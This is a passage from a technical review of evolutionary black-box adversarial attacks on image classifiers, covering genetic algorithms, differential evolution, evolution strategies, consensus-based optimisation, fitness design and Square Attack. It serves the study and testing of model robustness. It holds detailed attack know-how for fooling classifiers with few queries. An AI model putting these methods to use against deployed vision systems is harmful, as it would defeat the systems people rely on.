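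### POBA-GA and QuEry Attack

GenAttack stops at its first success, while *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) keeps searching for a smaller perturbation. A candidate's fitness depends only on the class probabilities until it changes the label, after which the fitness also includes a penalty for the size of the change. *POBA-GA* selects each new generation from both parents and children, so a good parent can survive indefinitely.

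POBA-GA's mutation multiplies a few of the pixel changes by random factors between 0 and 2. This can enlarge or shrink a change, but it can't reverse the change's direction or alter a pixel that hasn't been changed already. Every changed pixel, and the direction of its change, must therefore come from the starting population, which may be why Chen and colleagues vary the strength, number and size of the initial noise points.

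*A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) describes QuEry Attack, which focuses on untargeted attacks, an easier goal than GenAttack's. It can run with or without a limit on how much it changes the input. In the example images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the L∞ limit is 6/255, or about 0.024, less than half of GenAttack's. Sipper and colleagues report that the attack also worked against robust models and non-differentiable transformations of the input.

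### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution makes a new candidate from three randomly chosen members of the population:

new = x_a + F (x_b − x_c)

F is a fixed scaling factor, often around 0.5. The standard algorithm then mixes the result with an existing member, coordinate by coordinate, and keeps the fitter of the mixed candidate and that member. Using differences helps because the step size adjusts automatically. While the population is spread out, the differences are large and the search explores widely. As the members gather around a good region, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

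The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses this method without the mixing step. A candidate is just five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its red, green and blue values. Suppose F is 0.5 and the three members are:

| Member | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_a | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x_b | 14 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| x_c | 6 | 12 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
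| New candidate | 14 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1, clipped to 0 |

The new candidate changes a different pixel to a slightly different colour. To change more pixels, a candidate only needs five more numbers for each. Su and colleagues used 400 candidates, which cover a five-dimensional space well. In thousands of dimensions, differential evolution would stall, as a particle swarm does, because it cannot change a coordinate that has the same value in every candidate.

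The success rates are low, as expected with such a strict budget. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues changed the label of 16.04% of the images they tried against AlexNet, an early image classifier. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) repeated the experiment on 1,000 images and got 15.4%. Against the newer networks VGG-16 and Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries instead of 40,000, they got 11.1% and 7.1%.

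Making a network predict one chosen class is also difficult on small images. Williams and Li (2022), in *Art-Attack*, ran the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images against three networks, targeting every wrong class with at most 10,000 queries. Changing one pixel succeeded in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the network. Changing three pixels succeeded in 11% to 25%, and changing five did only slightly better, at 13% to 27%.

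The search may also add little on small images. Roith and colleagues point out that if each colour value can only go to one extreme or the other, a tester can try all eight resulting colours at every pixel. On a 224 by 224 image, that takes 8 × 224², or about 401,000 queries. By the same arithmetic, a CIFAR-10 image takes only 8,192, about a fifth of Su and colleagues' limit. An exhaustive search would miss any case that needs an intermediate colour, but if it failed, it would prove that no extreme colour works.

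### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy describes its population by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean m at the centre and a covariance matrix C that gives the shape of the cloud around it. The best-known version is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Leaving out some refinements, each generation does this:

xᵢ = m + σyᵢ,  with yᵢ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance C

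m ← Σ wᵢxᵢ

C ← (1 − c) C + c Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

The sums run over the fitter half of the candidates, and the best ones get the largest weights w. The small number c sets how quickly the old shape fades, and a separate rule adjusts the overall step size σ.

The last line lets the search learn which changes work together. If the successful candidates tend to brighten one pixel and darken another, the matrix entry for that pair becomes negative. Later samples are more likely to contain both changes. A genetic algorithm keeps no explicit record of these pairings.

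The record gets very large for images, because a symmetric matrix for n values has n(n + 1)/2 different entries. That is 4.7 million entries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 11.3 billion for a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values. At four bytes each, the 11.3 billion entries take up about 45 gigabytes. The algorithm also has to factorise the matrix to draw samples, and that work grows with the cube of n. Even with unlimited memory, the search would have too little data, because it has to infer billions of relationships from a few thousand fitness values.

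One solution is to keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so that each coordinate has its own variance and the search ignores correlations between coordinates. According to Dong and colleagues, the label-only attack EvoIBA does this. Another is tiling, which reduces the number of values by changing whole blocks of pixels together, as the revised AdversarialPSO does. A grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colours has 7,500 values, and its full covariance matrix has about 28 million distinct entries, which is manageable.

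The natural evolution strategy (NES) used in many attacks is simpler. It fixes the covariance and moves only the mean:

m ← m + (ησ/N) Σ f(m + σξₙ) ξₙ

Here the ξₙ are N samples of random noise, f is the fitness and η is a step size. Noise that led to a higher fitness gets a larger weight in the sum. For small σ, f(m + σξ) is roughly f(m) + σ∇f(m)·ξ. Multiplying this by ξ and averaging over many samples cancels the first term, because the noise is equally likely to point either way, and leaves σ∇f(m), a multiple of the gradient. In effect, NES estimates the gradient from scores and follows it, so it could be classed as either evolutionary search or gradient estimation. Alzantot and colleagues class an attack of this type as gradient estimation.

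### Consensus-based optimisation

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) resembles both a particle swarm and an evolution strategy. Its particles drift towards a weighted average of their own positions, called the consensus point:

c = Σ xₙ e^(−αf(xₙ)) / Σ e^(−αf(xₙ))

Here f is a loss, so lower is better. Suppose three particles have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 10, their shares of the average are about 71%, 26% and 4%. With α = 0 they would count equally, and with a very large α only the best would count.

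At each step a particle moves part of the way to c and also receives random noise in proportion to its distance from c:

x ← x − τλ(x − c) + √τ σ (x − c) ξ

The last multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, τ is the step length, λ sets the strength of the pull, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Particles far from the consensus explore widely, and the noise shrinks as they gather. Unlike a particle swarm, CBO doesn't use velocities or store past best positions.

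Roith and colleagues prove a link between NES and consensus hopping, a variant of CBO in which every particle jumps straight to the consensus point c and then receives noise of a fixed size. The consensus point therefore moves by a weighted average of noise samples, almost as the mean does in NES. The main difference is that the weights are e^(−αf), scaled to add up to one, instead of f itself. Both methods approximate a gradient step of size τ with an error of order τ^(3/2). The proof assumes infinitely many samples and a smooth f, and it does not cover ordinary CBO, whose noise depends on distance.

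Consensus hopping and NES performed almost identically in nearly all the experiments, which agrees with the theory, but CBO performed differently. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, all three methods succeeded on every image. CBO averaged 494 queries, compared with about 1,820 for NES and 840 for the better of two diagonal CMA-ES runs. The other CMA-ES run needed 984 queries and clipped its candidates to the budget, which makes many different candidates produce the same image.

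The next table gives results for tiled attacks on Inception-v3 with ImageNet images. The mean query counts cover successful attacks only. Roith and colleagues took the CMA-ES figures from earlier work, so those attacks probably used different images from the others.

| Optimiser | Failures, any wrong class | Mean queries | Failures, one chosen class | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1.7% | 10,164 |
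| CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 3.5% | 14,478 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 2.8% | 533 | 6.0% | 6,768 |
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 0.8% | 630 | 0.0% | 6,662 |

The full covariance matrix reduced failures in both kinds of attack, most clearly in the harder one, so it seems worth using once tiling makes it practical to compute.

Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO works best in easier settings and call its targeted results on ImageNet unsatisfactory. The results are clearly unsatisfactory for Inception-v3, but less clearly so for the other networks they tried. Against VGG-16, successful targeted attacks took an average of 3,591 queries with CBO and 4,662 with NES, and the failure rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, respectively.

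They also tried CBO on an MNIST network that its developers had trained to resist attacks. CBO lowered the network's accuracy to 88.53%, using a million queries in total over five runs. A standard white-box gradient attack lowered it to 89.62%, and another white-box attack did slightly better than CBO, at 88.0%.

### Pixels, tiles and shapes

The encoding, or what the numbers in a candidate stand for, can affect results as much as the choice of optimiser. Art-Attack is a good example because its search procedure is very simple. Williams and Li lay transparent coloured shapes over the picture and clip the result to an L∞ budget of 0.05. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten. A hundred circles take 700 numbers, compared with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

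The attack works on a single set of shapes instead of a population. At each step it copies the set, changes some properties of one shape and keeps the copy if its fitness is higher. After a while without improvement, it becomes more likely to give the shape completely new random values. It uses the same fitness function as GenAttack. Williams and Li tested the attack on the same 100 images, target classes and networks as the one-pixel attack.

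| Shapes | Success rate across three networks | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 5 triangles | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 5 rectangles | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 triangles | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 35 rectangles | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |
| 100 circles | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |

The search procedure is the same in every row, so the differences come from the encoding. Williams and Li suggest that networks are especially vulnerable to noise in small local patches. They limited the radius of each circle to about five pixels but let the other shapes be any size, so the advantage of many circles may come from their size as much as their shape.

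They also report that even their weakest setting beat GenAttack on all three networks. This comparison may be unfair to GenAttack, because they ran it on an 8 by 8 grid of noise, or 192 values. Such a grid helps on large ImageNet pictures but may be too coarse for pictures only 32 pixels wide. Alzantot and colleagues reached a 96.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 without a grid, though on a different network and with up to 100,000 queries.

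An encoding with fewer numbers is not always easier to search. Roith and colleagues described a perturbation with 150 numbers, three for the size and position of each of 50 squares. The squares had fixed colours and lay over a fixed pattern of vertical stripes. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, CBO failed on 20.9% of images and NES on 29.6%, whereas both had failed on about 1.5% with tiles. When CBO instead searched over the whole image, using randomly placed squares in place of Gaussian noise, its failure rate fell to 1.2%, so squares were a useful kind of change but a fixed list of 50 was a poor way to represent them.

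The encoding also has to suit the optimiser's steps. In the one-pixel experiments, CBO did about as well as differential evolution, with success rates of 7.5% to 15.0%, while NES reached only 1.7% to 3.1%. This is probably because NES, in its standard setting, samples only about 0.001 from the current candidate in each coordinate. If the image's width is scaled to 1, one pixel of a 224-pixel image is 0.0045 wide. Most samples would therefore fall on the same pixel and provide little information about the rest of the image.

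## What should the fitness function reward?

A fitness of 1 for an error and 0 for anything else gives the search no guidance at first, because every candidate scores 0 until one succeeds. Until then, a genetic algorithm picks its parents at random, a particle swarm has no best position to move towards, and the weighted sum that moves the mean in NES is zero.

Suppose the label changes only when 20 particular pixels are each set to the correct one of two extreme values. Choosing between the two values at random for each pixel succeeds about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). If the fitness improves a little with each correct pixel, a search that flips the 20 pixels one at a time and keeps the flips that help needs at most 21 queries.

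Label-only attacks, which start from a misclassified image, can use distance from the original image as their fitness, but this tends to take many queries. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022), which introduced SparseEvo, names the large number of queries as the main shortcoming of earlier label-only attacks that change few pixels. Counting errors also works better when each candidate runs on many inputs, as in weight repair, because the count can improve one input at a time.

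### Four ways to score a candidate

A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

With y as the true class and t as the target class, the main fitness functions are:

| Fitness | Formula | Direction of search |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | p_y | Down |
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | Up |
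| Margin | p_y − highest p of any other class | Down |
| Target-class log-probability | log p_t | Up |

Cross-entropy rises whenever p_y, the probability assigned to the correct class, falls, so rewarding high cross-entropy ranks candidates in the same order as rewarding low p_y. A particle swarm only compares fitness values, so it behaves the same with either. The choice matters when the algorithm uses the size of the fitness, as NES and CBO do, or when the tester subtracts a penalty from it. Lowering p_y from 0.99 to 0.98 adds only 0.01 to the cross-entropy, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69, although the network has probably been misclassifying the input for some time by then.

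The true class's probability alone doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With ten classes, the true class can rank first at just over 0.1 if the others share the rest equally, but rank second at 0.49 if another class has 0.51. The margin is the natural choice for untargeted attacks because it measures the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, which decides the label.

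The margin has a drawback as a fitness function, because the strongest rival class can change from one candidate to the next, and the margin's slope jumps when it does. *MMA Training* (2018), a paper on training robust networks, reports that these jumps made the gradients of a logit-based margin unstable. It therefore replaces the maximum over the other classes with a smooth approximation, which gives log((1 − p_y)/p_y). This depends only on p_y, the probability assigned to the correct class, so it no longer distinguishes one strong rival from many weak ones. Metaheuristics that only compare fitness values should have less trouble with the jumps and can keep the ordinary margin.

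For targeted attacks, GenAttack's fitness, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), ranks candidates in the same order as p_t, the probability of the target class. Alzantot and colleagues say that they included the probabilities of the other classes, 1 − p_t, because this made the search more efficient, and took logarithms to avoid numerical instability. The logarithm also makes selection much stricter. At a temperature of 1, GenAttack is 5.4 times as likely to choose a candidate with 10% for the target class as one with 2%, but would be only 1.08 times as likely if the fitness were p_t.

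### When the score goes flat

Softmax outputs saturate when one logit is far above the rest. If a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 22 and every other class 0, the true-class probability is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A candidate that lowers the top logit to 20 is progress, but its true-class probability is still 1 − 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, rounds both numbers to exactly 1, so the true-class probability, cross-entropy and margin are the same for both images.

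When the probability of class y is stored as 1 for two inputs, the log-probability of another class j can still distinguish them, with values such as −22 and −20, because computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers very close to 1. A black-box tester can use this to recover the margin between logits, since log p_y − log pⱼ = z_y − zⱼ. This fails if the service rounds its scores. At four decimal places, probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00004 both appear as 0, which has no logarithm.

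*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates saturation with a gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 network. With an L∞ budget of 0.031, the cross-entropy gradient vanished for almost every input value and the attack was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which cannot change any label, made the estimate of the network's robustness much more accurate. A margin between logits does not saturate in the same way, but it depends on their scale, so an extreme rescaling could also hide progress measured by the margin.

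Targeted log-probability flattens at the other end, as p_t approaches 1. This does not matter if the search stops at its first success, but it matters more when an attacker wants an image that will also fool other networks. In that case, which *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies, the gap between the target's logit and the others grows quickly at first, then stalls because widening it further barely lowers the cross-entropy loss.

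### Penalties and budgets

None of these formulas rewards a small change. One solution is a hard budget, which ignores the size of any change within the limit. The other is a distortion penalty:

fitness = loss − α‖δ‖

The weight α sets how much extra loss justifies a larger perturbation, and a sensible setting depends on n, the number of input values. Suppose an attack shifts every value by 0.05, lowers the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.2 and changes the label. The cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 1.61 regardless of n, but the L2 norm of the change is 0.05√n, which is seven times as large for a 224 by 224 colour image as for a CIFAR-10 image.

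| Picture | n | L2 norm | α | Fitness of altered image | Fitness of original | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.77 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.11 | Altered |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.77 | 1 | −1.16 | 0.11 | Original |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 19.40 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.11 | Altered |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 19.40 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.11 | Original |

At α = 0.1, a successful attack scores better than the original image on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet, even though the change per pixel and the effect on the network are the same. Dividing the norm by √n removes this difference. Squaring the norm instead increases it, making the penalty 49 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

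The original image can also score best in real experiments. Zarzecki and Arabas used cross-entropy minus an L2 penalty as the fitness, with a hard budget on the perturbation. (Their formula squares the norm, but their results fit the plain norm.) The original image always scores at least zero under this fitness, because its cross-entropy cannot be negative and its penalty is zero. But on CIFAR-10, with a penalty weight of α = 10 and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the average best score was negative for all seven optimisers, ranging from −6.7 to −45.5. The optimisers started from random points in the allowed cube, where the L2 norm is typically about 3.2 and the penalty therefore about 32. The searches still changed many labels, but the original image would usually have scored higher than the best image they found.

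POBA-GA adds its penalty for perturbation size only after a success, and its printed formula can then rank a successful candidate below every failed one. Chen and colleagues divide the penalty by the largest perturbation in the population at the first success and set its weight, α, to 3. A successful candidate with that largest perturbation therefore scores at most 1 − 3 = −2, while a failed candidate never scores below −1. POBA-GA still succeeded on 96% of images in one ImageNet test, so the software may handle this step differently. A safer rule is to rank any success above any failure, then compare successes by perturbation size and failures by margin.

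A soft limit is a compromise between a penalty and a budget. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolved a single perturbation meant to mislead a network on many images at once. An earlier attack had given zero reward to any candidate outside its bounds, which discards the information about how far outside it was. They instead used

fitness = misclassification − λ max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

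and lowered ε from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The L2 norm fell from about 110 to about 40, so the final perturbation was still slightly over the limit, as a soft penalty allows. It reduced the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 40.6%.

They also had to turn off elitism, because it had kept a random perturbation with a large norm ranked first for the rest of the run. The step that resets some pixels to zero applied only to that perturbation's children, which often became less damaging as a result and never ranked above it.

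### Three candidates, three rankings

Changing only the fitness function can reverse the order of candidates. The table below compares three altered versions of a horse photograph with the original. The last column is the cross-entropy minus 0.5 times the L2 norm.

| Image | Horse | Dog | L2 norm | Cross-entropy | Margin | Penalised fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
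| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.92 | −0.15 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

"Dog" is the strongest rival in every row. Cross-entropy ranks the three candidates A, B, C, while the margin ranks them B, A, C and the penalised fitness ranks them C, A, B. Only B has changed the label, but cross-entropy puts A above it because A has taken more probability away from "horse", even though that probability went to many classes. The penalised fitness puts B last, since C achieves nearly as much with a sixth of the change. With α = 4 instead of 0.5, the original would rank above all three.

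A very small change brought C close to an error, so C may still be the best starting point for finding a small adversarial perturbation. A search that keeps only the candidates that do best on one measure would lose either B or C.

### Searching for trade-offs

Multi-objective search treats error and distortion as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto set, and their objective values form the Pareto front. With margin and L2 norm as the objectives, B dominates A because it has a lower margin and a smaller change. The Pareto set then contains B, C and the original. If cross-entropy replaces the margin, A is also in the set, so the tester still has to choose a suitable loss. *MOS-Attack* (2025) uses several losses as objectives so that the search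 does not depend on any one of them.

Wang and colleagues point out that weighted sums can miss solutions where the front is not convex, so running a penalised search with many values of α might not find the whole front. Suppose three candidates have true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and perturbation sizes of 0, 0.6 and 1. None dominates another. The middle candidate has a lower value of probability + α × size than the untouched image only if α is below 0.5, and a lower value than the most heavily changed image only if α is above 1.25, so no α makes it the best of the three.

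NSGA-II, a common multi-objective algorithm, ranks candidates by dominance. The non-dominated candidates form front 1, the non-dominated ones among the rest form front 2, and so on. Within a front, NSGA-II favours candidates with few close neighbours, which keeps the trade-offs spread out. *PICA* (2021), a black-box attack, uses the algorithm to choose which perturbed images survive from a pool of parents and children.

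*Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) uses another algorithm, MOEA/D, which divides the task into many single-objective problems with different weights. In each problem, the gap between a candidate's value and the best value found so far is multiplied by a weight for each objective. The candidate's score is the largest of these weighted gaps, and lower is better. In the example above, with both weights at 0.5, the three candidates score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, so the second wins. The algorithm creates new candidates with differential evolution, mostly by combining solutions to problems with similar weights.

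In their main experiment, they attacked one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, which the network had classified with 99.28% confidence. The objectives were the number of changed pixels and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. They required the probability of "frog" to be below 0.2. The search had 3,072 variables, a population of 500 and 1,000 generations. They divided the initial population into eight groups to make it varied. The group at one extreme had large changes to at most 0.5% of the pixels, and the group at the other had small changes to as many as 95%.

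The perturbations in the final set ranged from 15 to more than 400 pixels. The network labelled three of the published examples "deer", with 50.3%, 45.9% and 41.8% confidence. One run can therefore produce both sparse and widespread perturbations, but the experiment used only one image, so we can't tell how reliably this happens.

Suzuki and colleagues also looked for a perturbation that would still fool the network when the image was rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction. They minimised the average probability of "frog" over the rotations, the standard deviation of that probability, and the L1 norm of the perturbation. An average alone can hide a few angles at which the network still gives the right answer. The standard deviation alone would reward an image that the network gets right at every angle, so they added limits on the probability. In the published example, the probability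 of "frog" stayed between 0.9% and 5.9% at all nine angles tested, though the network had already mistaken the unaltered frog for a cat at two of those angles.

A Pareto front includes more than successful attacks. The original image has the smallest possible perturbation, so it always stays at one end of the front unless a constraint excludes it. Suzuki and colleagues deliberately included it in the starting population for some tests. The tester still has to pick a point on the front, and the search may explore trade-offs that nobody needs. Wang and colleagues argue for limiting perturbation size for this reason, but they contradict themselves on whether the limited or the Pareto version of the earlier attack did better, so their comparison is inconclusive.

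### What the norms miss

These penalties, budgets and trade-offs rely on the norm measuring something a person would care about. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 2.77. Turning eight values from 0 to 1 gives 2.83 but leaves visible specks. An L∞ budget would separate these two cases. However, a uniform brightening of 0.05 and random speckle of ±0.05 have the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms.

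Limiting only one norm of a perturbation encourages large changes in whatever that norm doesn't measure. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, note that attacks which limit the number of changed pixels often don't limit the size of each change, which makes the attacks easy to detect. Their own attack aims to keep both the number and the size of the changes small.

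Chen and colleagues tried to design a measure closer to what people see. They altered 30 pixels in a small picture at nine strengths and found that differences between strengths were hard to see at either end of the range but clear in the middle. Their measure therefore applies an S-shaped curve to the change in each pixel. Strengthening a change from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.005 to the total, from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.24, and from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.02. In a POBA-GA test with different curve settings, using this measure instead of L2 as the penalty reduced the final L2 perturbation by about a quarter, with the same success rate and number of queries. This is evidence that the measure helps the search, but it doesn't show that people notice the changes less. The measure also scores each pixel separately and adds up the results, so a smooth pattern can score the same as scattered noise. Zarzecki and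 Arabas leave a perceptual loss, meant to reflect visible distortion better, to future work.

The visibility of a change also doesn't determine whether the right answer has changed. A person may notice heavy noise on a photograph and still see a horse. But a dozen or so white pixels could add a bar to a handwritten 1 and make it a 7, and the network would then be right to change its answer.

Detailed label sets cause a similar difficulty. Suzuki and colleagues counted related ImageNet labels as correct, so the search would not succeed if the model called a tabby a Persian cat. For a picture of a promontory, their list included cliff, valley and seashore. The search ended with the model labelling the picture "alp", a mountain label missing from the list. It is debatable whether that is a real error, but the fitness function counted it as one.

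### When the fitness rewards the wrong thing

A metaheuristic finds whatever improves the fitness, including results that the tester never meant to reward. For example, object detectors draw boxes around the things in a picture, and an obvious goal for an attack is to minimise the number of correct boxes. *A Large-Scale Multiple-Objective Method for Black-Box Attack against Object Detection* explains that this often works poorly because, when the attack suppresses the best box, another one close by can become the new correct detection. The paper proposes a second objective that rewards false boxes, which get in the way of replacements.

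Negative fitness values can make selection favor worse candidates. POBA-GA chooses each parent with probability equal to its fitness divided by the population's total, but every fitness is negative before the first success. Two candidates with scores of −0.8 and −0.1 would get probabilities of 89% and 11%, so the worse one would usually become a parent. POBA-GA partly makes up for this by keeping the fittest parents and children after each generation.

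Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, compared two fitness functions in a search that creates new images instead of altering existing ones. Each candidate is a list of numbers that a generative network turns into a picture of a requested class k. The functions are:

f₁ = 1 − p₍₁₎

f₂ = 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) + 1 − p_k

Here p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the classifier's two highest probabilities. f₁ rewards low confidence in any answer. f₂ rewards a close contest between the top two classes and a low probability for the requested class. Suppose the requested class is the digit 3:

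| Classifier's output | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for 9, 1% for 3 (wrong) | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 51% for 3, 49% for 9 (right) | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 50% each for two other digits (wrong) | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Both functions score a borderline correct answer above a confident error. Only f₂ gives its highest score to a wrong answer, so it produced a larger share of errors. With f₂, 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the CIFAR-10-style pictures were misclassified, compared with 24% and 58% with f₁. For the CIFAR-10 classes, f₁ also produced 247,634 correctly classified images whose top two probabilities were within 0.1 of each other, compared with 38,153 for f₂. The percentages are shares of all the images the search generated, so they are not comparable with the success rates of attacks on a fixed set of photographs.

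Neither function rewards variety, so rewarding it requires a separate term. With f₂, 73% of the 3s that the classifier mislabelled with over 90% confidence were labelled as 9s.

An image can also score well because the generator drew the wrong digit. If it draws a 9 instead of the requested 3, the classifier is correct to label it 9, but f₂ still rewards the image for its low probability of "3". Only someone looking at the images could separate these cases from real errors. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no labelling study. The search for digits alone produced 1.5 million images with each function.

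## Does population-based search beat random search and gradient attacks?

Population search beats blind guessing, in which a tester draws each candidate independently. It does less well against random search, which keeps one candidate, changes it at random and accepts only the changes that help. Gradient attacks usually need less computation than either, if the tester has the network's weights and the gradients are informative.

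### Seven optimisers on the same images

In August 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimisers from the Python library mealpy at their default settings. Five were a genetic algorithm, ordinary differential evolution and three versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE). The other two were the grey wolf optimiser, which moves candidates relative to the three best, and INFO, which uses weighted averages of candidates. Each had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 iterations. The targets were a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and the standard classifier ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

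The fitness was cross-entropy minus α times the size of the perturbation. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.2.

| Optimiser | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.14% | 97.40% | 92.21% | 75.32% | 63.64% |
| SHADE | 55.84% | 89.61% | 76.62% | 72.73% | 71.43% |
| JADE | 54.55% | 81.82% | 74.03% | 72.73% | 72.73% |
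| Differential evolution | 59.74% | 74.03% | 74.03% | 72.73% | 74.03% |
| SADE | 55.84% | 66.23% | 68.83% | 68.83% | 68.83% |
| Grey wolf | 10.39% | 62.34% | 79.22% | 77.92% | 79.22% |
| INFO | 53.25% | 53.25% | 54.55% | 54.55% | 51.95% |

The best optimiser depends on the penalty, α. Differential evolution leads when α is 0, the genetic algorithm when it is 0.1 or 1, and the grey wolf optimiser when it is 10 or 100. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the genetic algorithm and SHADE dominate because they combine high success rates with small perturbations, but the two don't dominate on success rate at the larger penalties.

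The samples are small. Every CIFAR-10 success rate is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet rate is a multiple of 1/20, which implies samples of 77 and 20 images. On CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 75 images (97.40%) and differential evolution on 57 (74.03%), a gap that is unlikely to be chance. But on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1 and α = 0.1, the genetic algorithm leads differential evolution by 90% to 80%, a difference of two images.

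The genetic algorithm's small perturbations were also hardly weaker than random noise within the same budget. Zarzecki and Arabas measure strength as the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. If each value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the strength is about ε/√3, or 0.115 at a budget of 0.2. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations averaged 0.112 at α = 0.1, though it did find more damaging arrangements of noise. SHADE reduced the strength to 0.082 at α = 10.

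### The runs without a penalty

The genetic algorithm succeeded on 57% of images without a penalty (α = 0), compared with 97% with one. This is odd, because without a penalty it only had to raise the cross-entropy. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty helps by pulling the population towards small perturbations that still cross the decision boundary. However, the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations were almost the same size with and without the penalty. Its average best score was also higher with the penalty, at 2.63 compared with 1.69, even after the penalty subtracted roughly 0.6.

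A more likely explanation is that the runs without a penalty barely searched. On CIFAR-10, every success at α = 0 came at step 1. (The study calls these steps queries, but the numbers only make sense as iterations of up to 500 queries.)

The grey wolf results also suggest this. In the standard algorithm, the random part of each move shrinks to zero by the final iteration, when every candidate moves to the average of the three leaders. An average of three independent random perturbations has a strength of ε/3, or 0.033 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.067 at 0.2. The study reports 0.0335 and 0.0658, as we would expect if the first iteration was also the last. A single iteration would also explain the grey wolf's low success rate, since averaging cancels much of the noise.

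If so, the α = 0 column roughly measures what random starting points achieve after at most one update. At a budget of 0.2, these points change the label on more than half of the images. The genetic algorithm adds about 40 percentage points at its best setting, and ordinary differential evolution about 14. INFO stays between 52% and 55% at every penalty, so it adds almost nothing.

This is not a fair random baseline, because it uses perhaps 1,000 of the 250,000 queries available to a full run. The study has no baseline that uses all 250,000 queries for random guesses or random search. It also leaves out particle swarms, gradient attacks and tuned settings, and tuning could change how the optimisers rank.

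The study uses repeated local searches to argue that the problem has many local optima, but a search that adjusts one pixel at a time can end in many places even when there is only one optimum. Suppose that a label changes once the total change to two pixels, δ₁ + δ₂, reaches 0.1. One run might stop at (0.1, 0) and another at (0.04, 0.06), because lowering either pixel in either result would bring back the correct label. Yet the problem has a single optimum by L2, at (0.05, 0.05). The repeated searches therefore don't prove that there are many local optima, although real networks are nonlinear and probably do have them.

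### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search with changes designed for image classifiers. For an L∞ budget, their attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε.
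3. Query the network and keep the square if the margin falls.
4. Repeat with smaller squares, following a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. After ten iterations their area halves, reducing their width to 35 pixels. Nearly every pixel stays at the limit of the budget throughout, because successful L∞ perturbations usually have values of ±ε almost everywhere.

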